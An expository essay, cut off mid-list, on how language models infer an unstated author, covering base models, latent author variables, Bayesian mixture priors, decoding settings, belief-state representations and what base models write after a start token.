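# Which author a language model assumes when the prompt does not specify one

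## Base models and the authors they infer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a document, it gives every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word) a probability of coming next. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes the definition in one line, as a conditional distribution

p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

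over the next token xᵢ, given all the tokens before it. To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the document and runs the model again on the result.

The probabilities come from training. Developers gather a very large body of text, the corpus, and have a neural network predict each token in it from the tokens before. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network so that it would have given the true token a higher probability. Every sentence gives the network several tokens to predict. The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), uses the example "The answer is a question". The network must predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the corpus for Reflection's model Beam contained 23.8 trillion tokens, including web text, computer code,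 and mathematical and scientific material.

Researchers call this stage pretraining and the resulting network a base model. A base model only continues documents. If the document so far is a question, the model may continue it with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Chatbots need a further stage of training, called post-training. As *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains, the software lays out the conversation as a script with two characters, a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. A base model can already do this to some extent. In 2021 Askell and colleagues got helpful replies from one by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Post-training changes the model itself so that it writes the Assistant's lines the way the developer wants. The methods include training on curated conversations,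 rewarding replies that people rate highly and training against a written specification of good conduct.

### Guessing the writer

Suppose a document begins like this:

> Bought these boots for my husband in October and the left sole has already

"Improved" or "arrived" would be grammatical here, but "started" and "split" are much better guesses because the sentence reads like a customer's complaint. That impression comes mostly from the word "already". If the word were "finally", the writer would more likely be someone pleased that a problem with her husband's boots, such as squeaking, had ended. The guess about the writer also helps predict the rest of the review, including the star rating, whether the word "refund" will appear, and how much the writer will know about how factories glue soles.

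An office email works the same way:

> Hi all, a quick reminder that timesheets are due by noon on Friday. If you haven't

Here the writer is probably someone who has to chase colleagues as part of their job and wants to avoid offending them, so "submitted yours yet, please" is a likely continuation. A model that didn't infer this would assign too much probability to threats or to an account of the writer's weekend.

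Networks learn to make such guesses, at least in simple cases. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a small language model on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value alone predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy. When the experimenters held that neuron at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote glowing or damning reviews, respectively.

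Andreas generalises from cases like this to two claims. The first is that language models, when predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. The second is that these representations then cause what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions cause what the person says. Andreas hedges both claims, which was warranted in 2022. In one sample that Andreas prints, a version of GPT-3 continued a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother's death. The model wrote that she always made it for them in childhood, a contradiction that an author with coherent memories would not write.

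The cleanest support comes from a toy experiment by Andreas, who imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who is not identified. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them. Five tokens into an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type.

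When the network wrote articles without any such help, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author, which is close to the make-up of the committee. So the network as a whole favored no single view of the toy world's facts, though nearly every article it wrote expressed one. Andreas writes that a language model "does not begin with a commitment to any specific set of beliefs"; it acquires one as the text gets longer. The web is much more varied than this experiment with three author types, because its authors differ in thousands of ways at once and some of its text effectively has no author. The experiment shows that learning to predict text can be enough to make a network infer authors, but not how far this holds for a large model trained on a real corpus.

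janus reached a similar picture by way of a comparison with physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course material, although those laws govern everything the student does. *Simulators* asks readers to think of GPT models in the same way. The network is a simulator, a fixed rule for how text develops, and the people and characters who appear in its output are simulacra, which come and go as the text changes. Knowledge, opinions and aims belong in the first place to the simulacra. A single network can write a convincing smuggler and a convincing customs officer, and it would be odd to ask which of the two it agrees with.

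### Latent author variables and their defaults

A latent author variable is a property of the writer that the text does not state but that helps to predict it. "Latent" is the statistician's word for something hidden that one has to infer. The variables at issue are these:

- identity: the writer's occupation, nationality, age and the like, or sometimes a particular named person
- views, political and religious ones above all
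- goals, meaning what the writer wants the text to achieve (to inform, to sell, to mislead)
- skill, whether at chess, at programming or at spelling
- date of writing
- whether the writer is a human being or an AI system

A test that Andreas describes shows that the inferred author's goals also affect what a model writes, though goals seem less visible in text than spelling. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With a generic introduction, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. With an introduction that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully, it answered 58% truthfully, and after a few samples of conspiracy theory, below 20%. The introductions gave no information about the questions and changed only what sort of person seemed to be answering.

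Several of these variables tend to occur together, and the group is usually called a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across the documents of one speaker. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona as long as their values stay the same. A persona is worth inferring because what the first paragraph reveals about the writer still holds in the tenth.

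A model may need to keep track of the people in a text as well as its author. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes, what David wants, and the implied author, who knows more than Linda.

A prompt often gives little information about its author. "The boots arrived on Tuesday" could come from a happy customer, a furious one, a novelist or a warehouse clerk. The model still has to assign probabilities to these possibilities. A latent author variable's default is the value, or distribution of values, that the model gives it when the prompt provides no information about it. In the toy encyclopedia, the default for author type was roughly one third for each type.

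The default is therefore usually a range of possible authors and only rarely a single person. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes base models as mixtures over writers whose states the training data never label. Kang and colleagues point out that, as a result, two speakers sampled from a base model given the same few demographic facts may well contradict each other about everything else. They do not count this as an error, because a short description fits many people and the samples are two of them.

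### Three readings of a default

If a base model is given one neutral word and repeatedly continues in the voice of a calm, educated English speaker, this could mean at least three things.

On the population reading, the voice is a learned estimate of who usually writes text that starts this way. Much of that text in the corpus comes from calm, educated speakers of English, and the model's output reflects the mix of writers, just as the toy network's output reflected the committee. If this reading is right, a model trained on a different corpus should have a different voice.

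On the document reading, the network instead infers a kind of document, such as an encyclopedia entry or a help page, and the voice comes with the genre. The document need not have a particular author. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting. The model closed a quotation mark and several brackets, then filled in the technical settings of a Jupyter notebook (a file format that mixes notes and code), down to the version number of the programming language. Opus 4.6 has been through post-training, but Marks and colleagues find that outside dialogues its continuations look very similar to a base model's. Software writes these notebook settings, so there is no author whose politics we could ask about. Andreas also grants that real corpora contain text from automated processes with no intention behind it.

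The population and document readings can both be partly true, because knowing the kind of document narrows down the author, and vice versa. They differ on whether the model represents a writer in addition to the genre.

On the goal reading, the network has aims or an outlook of its own, and these show in the default voice because an empty prompt gives it no other role to play. This is a minority position about base models. Marks and colleagues mention in a footnote the view that even a base model is an agent using its predictions for its own ends, but they call it especially extreme and set it aside. janus argues against a similar idea, that a GPT model is an agent whose only wish is to play roles. During pretraining nobody samples the network's output and scores the results, so nothing in the process rewards the network for preferring some consequences to others. janus calls the existence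 of an agent behind the roles "an additional hypothesis" and had seen no evidence for it. But janus leaves open whether training for prediction reliably produces a network that only predicts, and opinions about who or what acts in a trained model vary widely.

A dominant type of author in the corpus, a dominant genre, or a goal would each produce a steady voice, so we cannot tell from repetition alone which of the three is the cause.

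### Why the base model is the place to look

Developers give a chatbot its default voice through post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as taking a network that can play many characters and teaching it to play a particular one by default. If a chatbot is cautious and mildly progressive, this may come from the corpus, from the people who rated its answers or from the company's written guidelines, and the chatbot's answers alone cannot show how much came from each. Finding out what prediction produced by itself requires examining the base model, which is the network as it was before post-training.

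Kang and colleagues had the base and post-trained versions of seven models continue human conversations from five collections. The base versions predicted the real human replies about as well as their own. The post-trained versions predicted their own replies very well and the human ones markedly less well, as one would expect of systems trained towards a single consistent voice.

Base models are less untouched than the definition suggests, because their pretraining data can include text in the instruction format that developers normally keep for post-training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists such data among its pretraining ingredients, and the 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens that *Motif 3* (2026) describes include instruction-like text from a collection that NVIDIA publishes. Web text adds to this, since information about earlier chatbots ends up in later corpora. If a recent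 base model writes like a helpful assistant without being prompted to, the reason may simply be that its training data contained a lot of text from such assistants.

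## What probability theory predicts when the author is unknown

If a base model matched its corpus perfectly, probability theory would determine its default author, and no experiment would be needed to find it. No real model matches its corpus perfectly, but the ideal case is a useful baseline for what the default would look like if it were only a learned estimate of who writes.

Let z stand for the author, meaning everything about the writer that the text does not state. Then

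p(text | prompt) = Σ_z p(text | prompt, z) p(z | prompt)

For each possible author, the formula multiplies the probability that this author wrote the prompt by the probability that this author would continue it with this text, then adds up the products. Statisticians call the result a mixture. Kang and colleagues start from the same formula, but with an integral instead of a sum because moods and beliefs come in degrees.

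The factor p(z | prompt) is the posterior, the probability of each author z given the prompt. When the prompt is empty, the posterior equals the prior, p(z), which is each author's share of the corpus.

### An example with three authors

Take an invented corpus in which news reporters wrote 60% of the documents, customers reviewing products wrote 30% and diarists wrote 10%. The three types tend to open differently:

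| First word | Reporters (60%) | Customers (30%) | Diarists (10%) | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 50% | 20% | 10% | 37% |
| "I" | 2% | 30% | 60% | 16.2% |
| any other word | 48% | 50% | 30% | 46.8% |

The last column is the mixture. For "I" it is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.162, which is the probability an ideal model would give "I" after an empty prompt.

Suppose the first word is "I". Reporters contributed 0.012 of that 0.162, customers 0.09 and diarists 0.06. Dividing each by the total gives posterior probabilities of 7% for the reporter, 56% for the customer and 37% for the diarist. Suppose also that "bought" follows an opening "I" in 20% of reviews, 2% of diaries and 1% of news stories. If the next word is "bought", the customer's probability rises to 93%.

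The same calculation is quicker with odds. Reporters' documents outnumber diarists' by six to one, but a diarist is thirty times as likely to open with "I", so after that word the odds are five to one that the author is a diarist. Each further word multiplies the odds, so the prior, which matters a great deal for a one-word prompt, hardly matters after a page of text.

### How the choice of token changes the apparent author

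If the software draws each token with the probability the model gives it, the finished documents will be 60% news, 30% reviews and 10% diaries. As in the toy encyclopedia Andreas imagined, each document settles on one kind of writer as it gets longer.

Greedy decoding behaves very differently because the software always takes the most likely token. In the example, it opens with "The" every time (assuming that no single word in the last row reaches 37%). The posterior probability of a reporter is then 81%, so the second word is probably one that reporters use, and the same pattern continues to the end of the text. Ten thousand runs all produce the same news story. Someone who saw only these runs might conclude that the model has a single, very stable persona, although its probabilities still assign 40% of documents to other people.

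Greedy decoding may not even pick the most common type of author, because it also favors types that share a stock opening. In a variant of the example, diaries are still a tenth of the documents, but half of them open with "Dear", while no first word starts more than 5% of news stories or of reviews. Then "Dear" starts 5% of the corpus, and no other word starts more than about 4.5% (as long as diarists otherwise vary their openings too). Greedy decoding therefore writes a diary every time.

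Most software uses settings between these extremes. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If each document began with a byline naming the author's type, a temperature of 0.5 would change the shares of 60, 30 and 10% to 78, 20 and 2%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With that total set to 90%, the model would never produce the diarists' byline.

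### What the weights count

The prior weights each person by the number of documents they have in the corpus. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents: two reporters wrote 30 news stories each, and 30 customers and ten diarists wrote one document each. The reporters are 2 of the 42 people, less than 5%, but they have 60% of the prior. Someone who has posted daily for ten years outweighs thousands of people who posted once, and people with no documents in the corpus have no weight.

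If an empty prompt marks the start of a document, each kind of author should be weighted by its share of documents. If the model can't tell where in a document it is, the weights should be shares of tokens, because a random spot in the corpus is more likely to fall inside a long document than a short one. If a news story has 800 tokens, a review 100 and a diary entry 400, weighting by tokens raises reporters to 87% and lowers customers from 30% to about 5%, behind the diarists. Developers also shift the weights when they filter the corpus or repeat some sources during training.

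"The average author" can be a misleading summary, because that person may not exist. Suppose a corpus was written by three equally large groups: American men over forty, American women under forty and British men under forty. Two thirds of the authors are American, two thirds are men and two thirds are under forty. An experimenter who asks about each trait separately and combines the most likely answers will describe an American man under forty, even though no one in the corpus fits that description.

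Whole samples from an ideal model do not have this problem, since each follows one author. Kang and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for experiments that use base models to simulate human subjects. If a run reveals a new trait of the speaker, the experimenter should add it to the prompt before asking the next question, so that the answers stay consistent.

### Why the posterior averages out to the prior

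The posterior moves around from prompt to prompt, but its average over the corpus cannot. Let x be a prompt and p(x) its frequency in the corpus. Then

Σ_x p(x) p(z | x) = Σ_x p(x, z) = p(z)

The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The second adds up the cases in which z is the author across all possible prompts, which gives z's overall frequency. In the example, the reporter's posterior is 81.1% after "The", 7.4% after "I" and 61.5% after any other word. These average to 60% when weighted by how often each opening occurs.

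If we sample from an ideal model without adjusting its probabilities, using prompts taken at random from its corpus, any trait of the author should appear in the continuations as often as it does in the corpus. This is a calibration identity. If 8% of the corpus's authors are vegetarians and 20% of the model's are, the decoding settings may have sharpened the distribution, or the model may fit its corpus badly. The prompts may have been an unfair sample of the corpus, or the classifier that labels authors as vegetarian may work differently on machine text. The identity rules out the common explanation that the model defaults to the majority when the author is uncertain. Uncertainty does not inflate a trait on average, because the model should spread its samples over the candidates.

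The identity does not determine how a model should continue any single prompt. After "I", the ideal model correctly writes as a customer 56% of the time, nearly double the customers' share of the corpus. The same caution applies to near-empty prompts such as "Actually,", which people mostly use when they disagree with someone. The model's output after such a prompt reveals a posterior, which may be close to the prior or some way off.

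### In-context learning as inference about the source

The formula assumes that the network does something close to Bayesian inference, updating probabilities by the rule above. The best-known argument that language models do this was an attempt to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the network. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 predicts "Polish" as the most likely next word, although nobody trained it to learn from lists.

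In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) apply the mixture formula to in-context learning. Their z is a "concept" that runs through a whole document, such as the usual plan of a short biography: name, nationality, occupation. To predict biographies well, a network has to infer the plan from the first few sentences. A list of names and nationalities is strong evidence for that plan, so the network continues the text according to it.

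"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves a version of this for a simplified world. Each document starts with a random draw of a concept from a prior. A hidden Markov model then produces the text. It moves at random between hidden states, with odds set by the concept, and emits a token at each move. A list of examples complicates the proof because it is an unlikely document, since biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof compares each rival concept with the true one. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to the truth is its relative prior times exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially, whatever its prior. r is negative when the evidence inside each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the jumps between examples.

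Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. A network trained on a single concept gained nothing from extra examples, as expected if the skill consists of telling concepts apart. The networks also failed on prompts from five concepts outside the training mixture, as Bayes' rule predicts, because an author with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero.

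The theory does not account for one result in these experiments. On the smallest vocabulary, a 16-layer transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) reached 85% accuracy, while an older kind of recurrent network reached 96%, even though the transformer had slightly better loss on held-out text. So a network that fits the corpus better can still be worse at inferring a prompt's source.

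Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that this kind of ability was bound to appear. If the training text comes from several sources, the context carries information about which one is active, and any network that minimizes its prediction error has to use it. They calculated how fast the error should fall from one position to the next for several simple processes, and the transformers they trained converged on those curves. For processes whose statistics stay constant over time, an ideal predictor is on average most uncertain at the first token. A default that is only a prior should therefore be broader than what the same model writes a paragraph later. Riechers and colleagues also show that performance on one source depends on the whole collection of sources in training, so adding many documents by one type of author changes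 the defaults for everyone else. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy settings to large models in practical use.

If models are Bayesian, researchers can elicit their priors without an empty prompt. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with a method from psychology in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, repeating this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. When every answer is a sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of answers converges to the prior regardless of the starting age. GPT-4's prior for a coin's chance of landing heads was U-shaped, with most of the weight on coins that land nearly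 always heads or nearly always tails. Experiments with people give a similar shape. GPT-4 is post-trained, so its priors may differ from those of its corpus, but a similar loop could in principle alternate between guessing an author and writing as that author.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which seriously challenges the assumption behind the method. They tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant, as with patients in a drug trial. If the model makes up several patients before predicting the outcome for the next one, its prediction, averaged over many such inventions, must match the prediction it would make without them, because imaginary patients contain no new information. On synthetic data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and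 GPT-4 passed this test over short runs. Over longer runs, their predictions drifted in certain settings, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

That is right for exact Bayesian inference, at least in these models. They could still approximate it well over short stretches, which is most of what the argument about default authors needs. But if a model's own words push its later predictions in some direction, a trait that appears on the third page of a sample may come from that drift, so the opening sentences are a better guide to the prior.

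### Belief states, and the state before any evidence

All of this concerns what models write. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior inside the network. They trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models, for which one can calculate exactly what an ideal observer would conclude at each point. The observer's belief state η is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state of the process. When a token x arrives, the list changes by the rule

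η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. Multiplying by the column of ones (the bold-looking 1 at the end) adds up the entries, and the division makes the new list sum to one. This is Bayes' rule for a source that can change as it goes.

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. In one process, the points an observer can reach form an intricate fractal, so reproducing them was a demanding test. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations at the transformer's last layer and fitted a linear map from them to the belief states, which reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not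 create the pattern.

In a second process, some distinct belief states predict the same next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but only loosely matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Similarly, two writers who would choose the same next word can diverge ten sentences later, and a network that represented them identically would then predict badly.

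Before the network has read anything, its belief state should be the prior, which for a process whose statistics are constant is the share of time that the process spends in each hidden state. In the example of the three authors, the prior is the point (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), inside the triangle and nearest to the reporter's corner. If the representation is linear, the activations at that point are a weighted average of the activations the network would have if it were certain that the author was the reporter, the customer or the diarist. A researcher could easily mistake this average for a fourth author with a bland character. Shai and colleagues suggest treating the different users in training data as separate components of one large process. The network then has to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in.

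The experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. Natural language would need more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress any belief state. The experiments also did not test whether the network carries out the updating rule or arrives at the same numbers some other way.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more realistic text. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations, at every token, in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden variable, and it changed about every 20 tokens. The text still looked ordinary. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe identified the active direction 57.7% of the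 time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the Gemma model's exact probabilities. It accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal observer's posterior. The small transformer therefore tracked a weak hidden influence on natural-looking prose, though far from perfectly.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) then tested six full-size open models on long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so probably absent from any corpus. At the best layer, linear probes recovered 83 to 99% of the variation in the belief states. When the experimenters edited the activations to encode a different belief state, the predictions changed to match it, while random edits had no such effect. The strict rule that a model cannot infer a source missing from its training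 data evidently does not apply to large models, whose range of possible sources is much wider than the authors in their corpus.

But these results are weak evidence about defaults. The predictions settled only after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the main probes used positions beyond 15,000, and readings from early in the string were visibly coarser. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well. They show that a large model can hold a posterior after a great deal of evidence, whereas a default is what the model assumes before it has any. It is also unclear whether variables like the author's identity take this form. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such triangles, and their counterparts with more corners, in pretrained language models. Only one cluster of features had support from both prediction and intervention,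 and the question remains open for abstract variables of natural language such as the mode of discourse.

### Do real base models match human text?

The whole argument so far relies on identities that hold for a model that matches its corpus, but a real network has limited capacity and finite training. The most direct check is Kang and colleagues' comparison of base models with their post-trained versions. It used Reddit threads, two collections of chats between people and AI systems (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two collections in which people carry out a set task, such as booking a restaurant (MultiWOZ) or planning a trip (DialOp). For each conversation, every model wrote eight versions of a human speaker's next turn.

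The first measure, perplexity, reflects how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a model matches human writing, it should predict human text about as well as its own. The second measure, MAUVE, sorts human and model replies into clusters by meaning and compares the share of each set that falls in each cluster. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. The table gives perplexities for one pair, Qwen2.5-14B, and the range of MAUVE scores over the six pairs with full results.

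| Corpus | Base: human text / own text | Post-trained: human text / own text | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 12.9 / 16.5 | 32.2 / 2.8 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 3.8 / 7.4 | 5.9 / 2.5 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 3.5 / 6.2 | 12.6 / 2.2 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.1 / 6.3 | 20.1 / 1.7 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 12.3 / 8.1 | 57.3 / 2.5 | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

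On the first three corpora, the base models' text is close to human text as measured by MAUVE. Llama-3.1-8B scores lowest on both chat collections, where the other five base models score at least 0.95. The post-trained models mostly score much lower. The effect of post-training varies by developer. It changed Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model much less than the Qwen models, and on WildChat the Mistral model's own text still had higher surprisal under the model than the human text did.

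Kang and colleagues describe the base models' perplexities as near parity, but on WildChat the model's own text is roughly twice as surprising as the human text. The surprise of human text under a model is on average at least as high as the uncertainty inherent in human writing, so if the model's own text is more surprising still, the model must be spreading its probability more widely than people do. All six base models show this pattern on every corpus except DialOp, where four of the six reverse it. A narrow, repetitive default would require the model to spread its probability less widely than people do. The comparison is imperfect because some of the human conversations may have been in the training data, which would make them less surprising, and because a wide spread over tokens can come from stray words as well as from a wide range of authors.

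The results on the two task-based corpora do not fit the prediction. On MultiWOZ, two of the post-trained models even score slightly above their base versions. A web corpus probably contains very little text from people working through a written list of goals. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that base models sometimes give replies that do not belong in the conversation, or lose track of what the speaker wanted over a long exchange.

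They report two further differences between simulated and human authors. First, base models have trouble ignoring what they know. They can reproduce typical human mistakes, but usually make them less often than real people do, so a simulated author may be too skilled. Second, when simulated people fill in personality questionnaires, their traits correlate more strongly with each other than real people's do. A model may therefore produce each trait at about the right frequency but still get the combinations wrong, which checking one trait at a time would miss.

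All five corpora are in English, and in all of them the model had a conversation to condition on. The scores therefore test the posterior after a fair amount of evidence. A base model could score well despite a skewed prior, since a few turns of dialogue would correct it. Kang and colleagues leave open which groups of people are over- or under-represented in the mixture that pretraining produces.

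## What models write when given almost nothing

To see a model's prior, an experimenter has to remove the conversations that Kang and colleagues supplied. But a transformer computes each prediction from the tokens it has already read, so even an "empty" prompt must contain at least one token.

### The start-of-text token

A nearly empty prompt usually contains a special token that stands for no word. Developers put this token in front of the training text, and the network learns to follow it with whatever documents tend to begin with. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral models have such a start token, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. For OLMo and OpenAI's older models, experimenters have used the marker that separates documents, because the text after it also begins a document.

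Given an empty prompt, a model predicts how a document begins. The first lines often reveal the kind of document well before they reveal the writer. Web pages open with titles and dates, and program files with license notices or lists of software libraries. A furious letter and a grateful one may both start with "Dear Sir or Madam".

What the start token implies also depends on how the developers used it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) gave each dataset its own start token. A single shared token would not have indicated which dataset to draw the next token from. When developers mark sources this way, a prompt containing only the start token already partly specifies the author.

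The effect of leaving out the start token varies widely between models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports on a model whose training text always began with this token. Without it, the model's loss on held-out text rose from 2.69 to 7.56, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The effect is much smaller in large released models. When Peng and colleagues removed the token, the loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 2.66 to 2.79, and that of a Mistral model fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. These figures measure how well the models predict ordinary text, so they don't show which author a model assumes by default, but they are a reason to check whether an experiment on "empty" prompts included the token.

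### Base models with only a start token

An early large sample comes from a privacy study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote 200,000 texts, each prompted with only a start token. The software sampled each token from the 40 most likely. The experimenters were looking for memorized text, so they examined the samples to which the model assigned the highest likelihood. They found the complete MIT software license and several hundred copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a video streaming site. A lawyer presumably wrote those guidelines, but a model can reproduce memorized text without representing its author.

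Later tests were smaller and covered more models. *Fingerprinting LLMs with unconditioned distribution* (2023) reports that Davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, mostly wrote film reviews and lists of characters from films and video games. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote part of a Java file for a demonstration web service. Three other OpenAI models, two of them sold as models for ordinary language, wrote nearly the same file.

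The same blogger repeated the greedy test on open models in a follow-up, *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024). *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (Bansal and Sanghavi, 2025) includes the opening of one text generated by OLMo-1B. The table lists what these base models wrote, and the last column is a guess at who would write each text.

| Base model | Text after the start token | Plausible writer |
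|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Question about checkboxes in a web framework, with topic tags | Programmer who is stuck |
| OLMo 1.7 | Question about sharing a variable between two JavaScript files | Programmer who is stuck, probably a beginner |
| Llama 3 8B | Multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer | Probably a program that fills in templates |
| Mistral | "The 10 Best Things to Do in Tulsa, Oklahoma" | Travel writer or a website chasing search traffic |
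| JetMoE | First lines of a C program | Programmer |
| Gemma | The start token, repeated without end | Nobody |
| OLMo-1B | Prose on how the coronavirus pandemic changed people's lives | Journalist, or a student with an essay due |

The writers in this list don't share a single character. Their text reveals some of the latent author variables much sooner than others. The OLMo 1.7 question shows its writer's goal (to get help) and rough level of skill within two sentences, but nothing in the table indicates any writer's politics.

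The 2024 post instead concludes that Meta probably mixed exam-like material into the pretraining corpus, because arithmetic questions like those Llama 3 wrote are rare on the web. That is plausible, but the post also gives a counterexample. JetMoE's developers say they used such material, and their model wrote ordinary C code.

Most rows in the table rest on one greedy sample, and greedy decoding can produce a rare kind of document, as it did with the diaries that open with "Dear". The most probable text can even be malformed. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) compares a model's most probable short-story endings of a given length, and one 12-token ending is "Her mom had to take her to the hospital for her". Gemma's endless start tokens may be a similar case, though the 2024 post also mentions a faulty download as a suspected cause.

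Raising the temperature brings the variety back, but not immediately. In the 2023 test, models often still produced the greedy text word for word at temperatures up to about 0.2, where a token that was twice as likely as another becomes 32 times as likely. Above that the texts varied, although the models that had produced the Java file still wrote mostly code at fairly low temperatures.

Temperature also has an effect that builds up as a text gets longer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, while the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continued web text. At temperature 1 the entropy stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures it fell as the text went on, because a run of unsurprising tokens makes the model more confident about the next one. A low sampling temperature may therefore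 be part of the reason a voice grows steadier over a page.

Bansal and Sanghavi offer indirect evidence that start-token samples include many kinds of text. Training a model on a new task tends to damage its old abilities. To limit the damage, they had OLMo-1B write texts from the start token alone and mixed these into its training on mathematics problems. This preserved the old abilities better than mixing in some of the real pretraining data. If the samples had all been travel lists, they would probably have preserved few other abilities. But the experiment measured test scores, not what kinds of text the model had written.

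One small informal experiment seems to contradict this. It tested a compressed copy of the Llama 3 8B base model and found no structured output after empty or one-token prompts. Language typical of an assistant appeared only after a short instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." With about 20 runs per condition, even zero matches would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Stray text from the command-line program also leaked into the runs with no prompt. The test fed each output back in as the next prompt, which encourages repetition, and it counted only matches to a list of patterns such as headings, bullet points and phrases about roles or goals, so it would have missed a paragraph of plain news prose. The result is some evidence that this base model rarely writes like an assistant unprompted, but poor evidence that it writes nothing coherent, since Llama 3 8B produced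 a coherent arithmetic question with the right answer in the 2024 test.

Base models sometimes collapse into repetition, but they usually don't when the prompt gives them a topic. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) reports loops or near-empty output from the base model Gemma-2-2B on 2.1% of 900 prompts, and from Llama-3.1-8B on 8.1%. Those prompts named a subject and asked for a story or an explanation.

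### Sixteen models and 36 neutral prompts

For a systematic count of what models write with no topic, the main source is Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*. They wrote 36 short prompts without names or subject words, six in each of six styles:

- conversational openers, such as "Actually,"
- openers for reasoning, such as "Let's think step by step."
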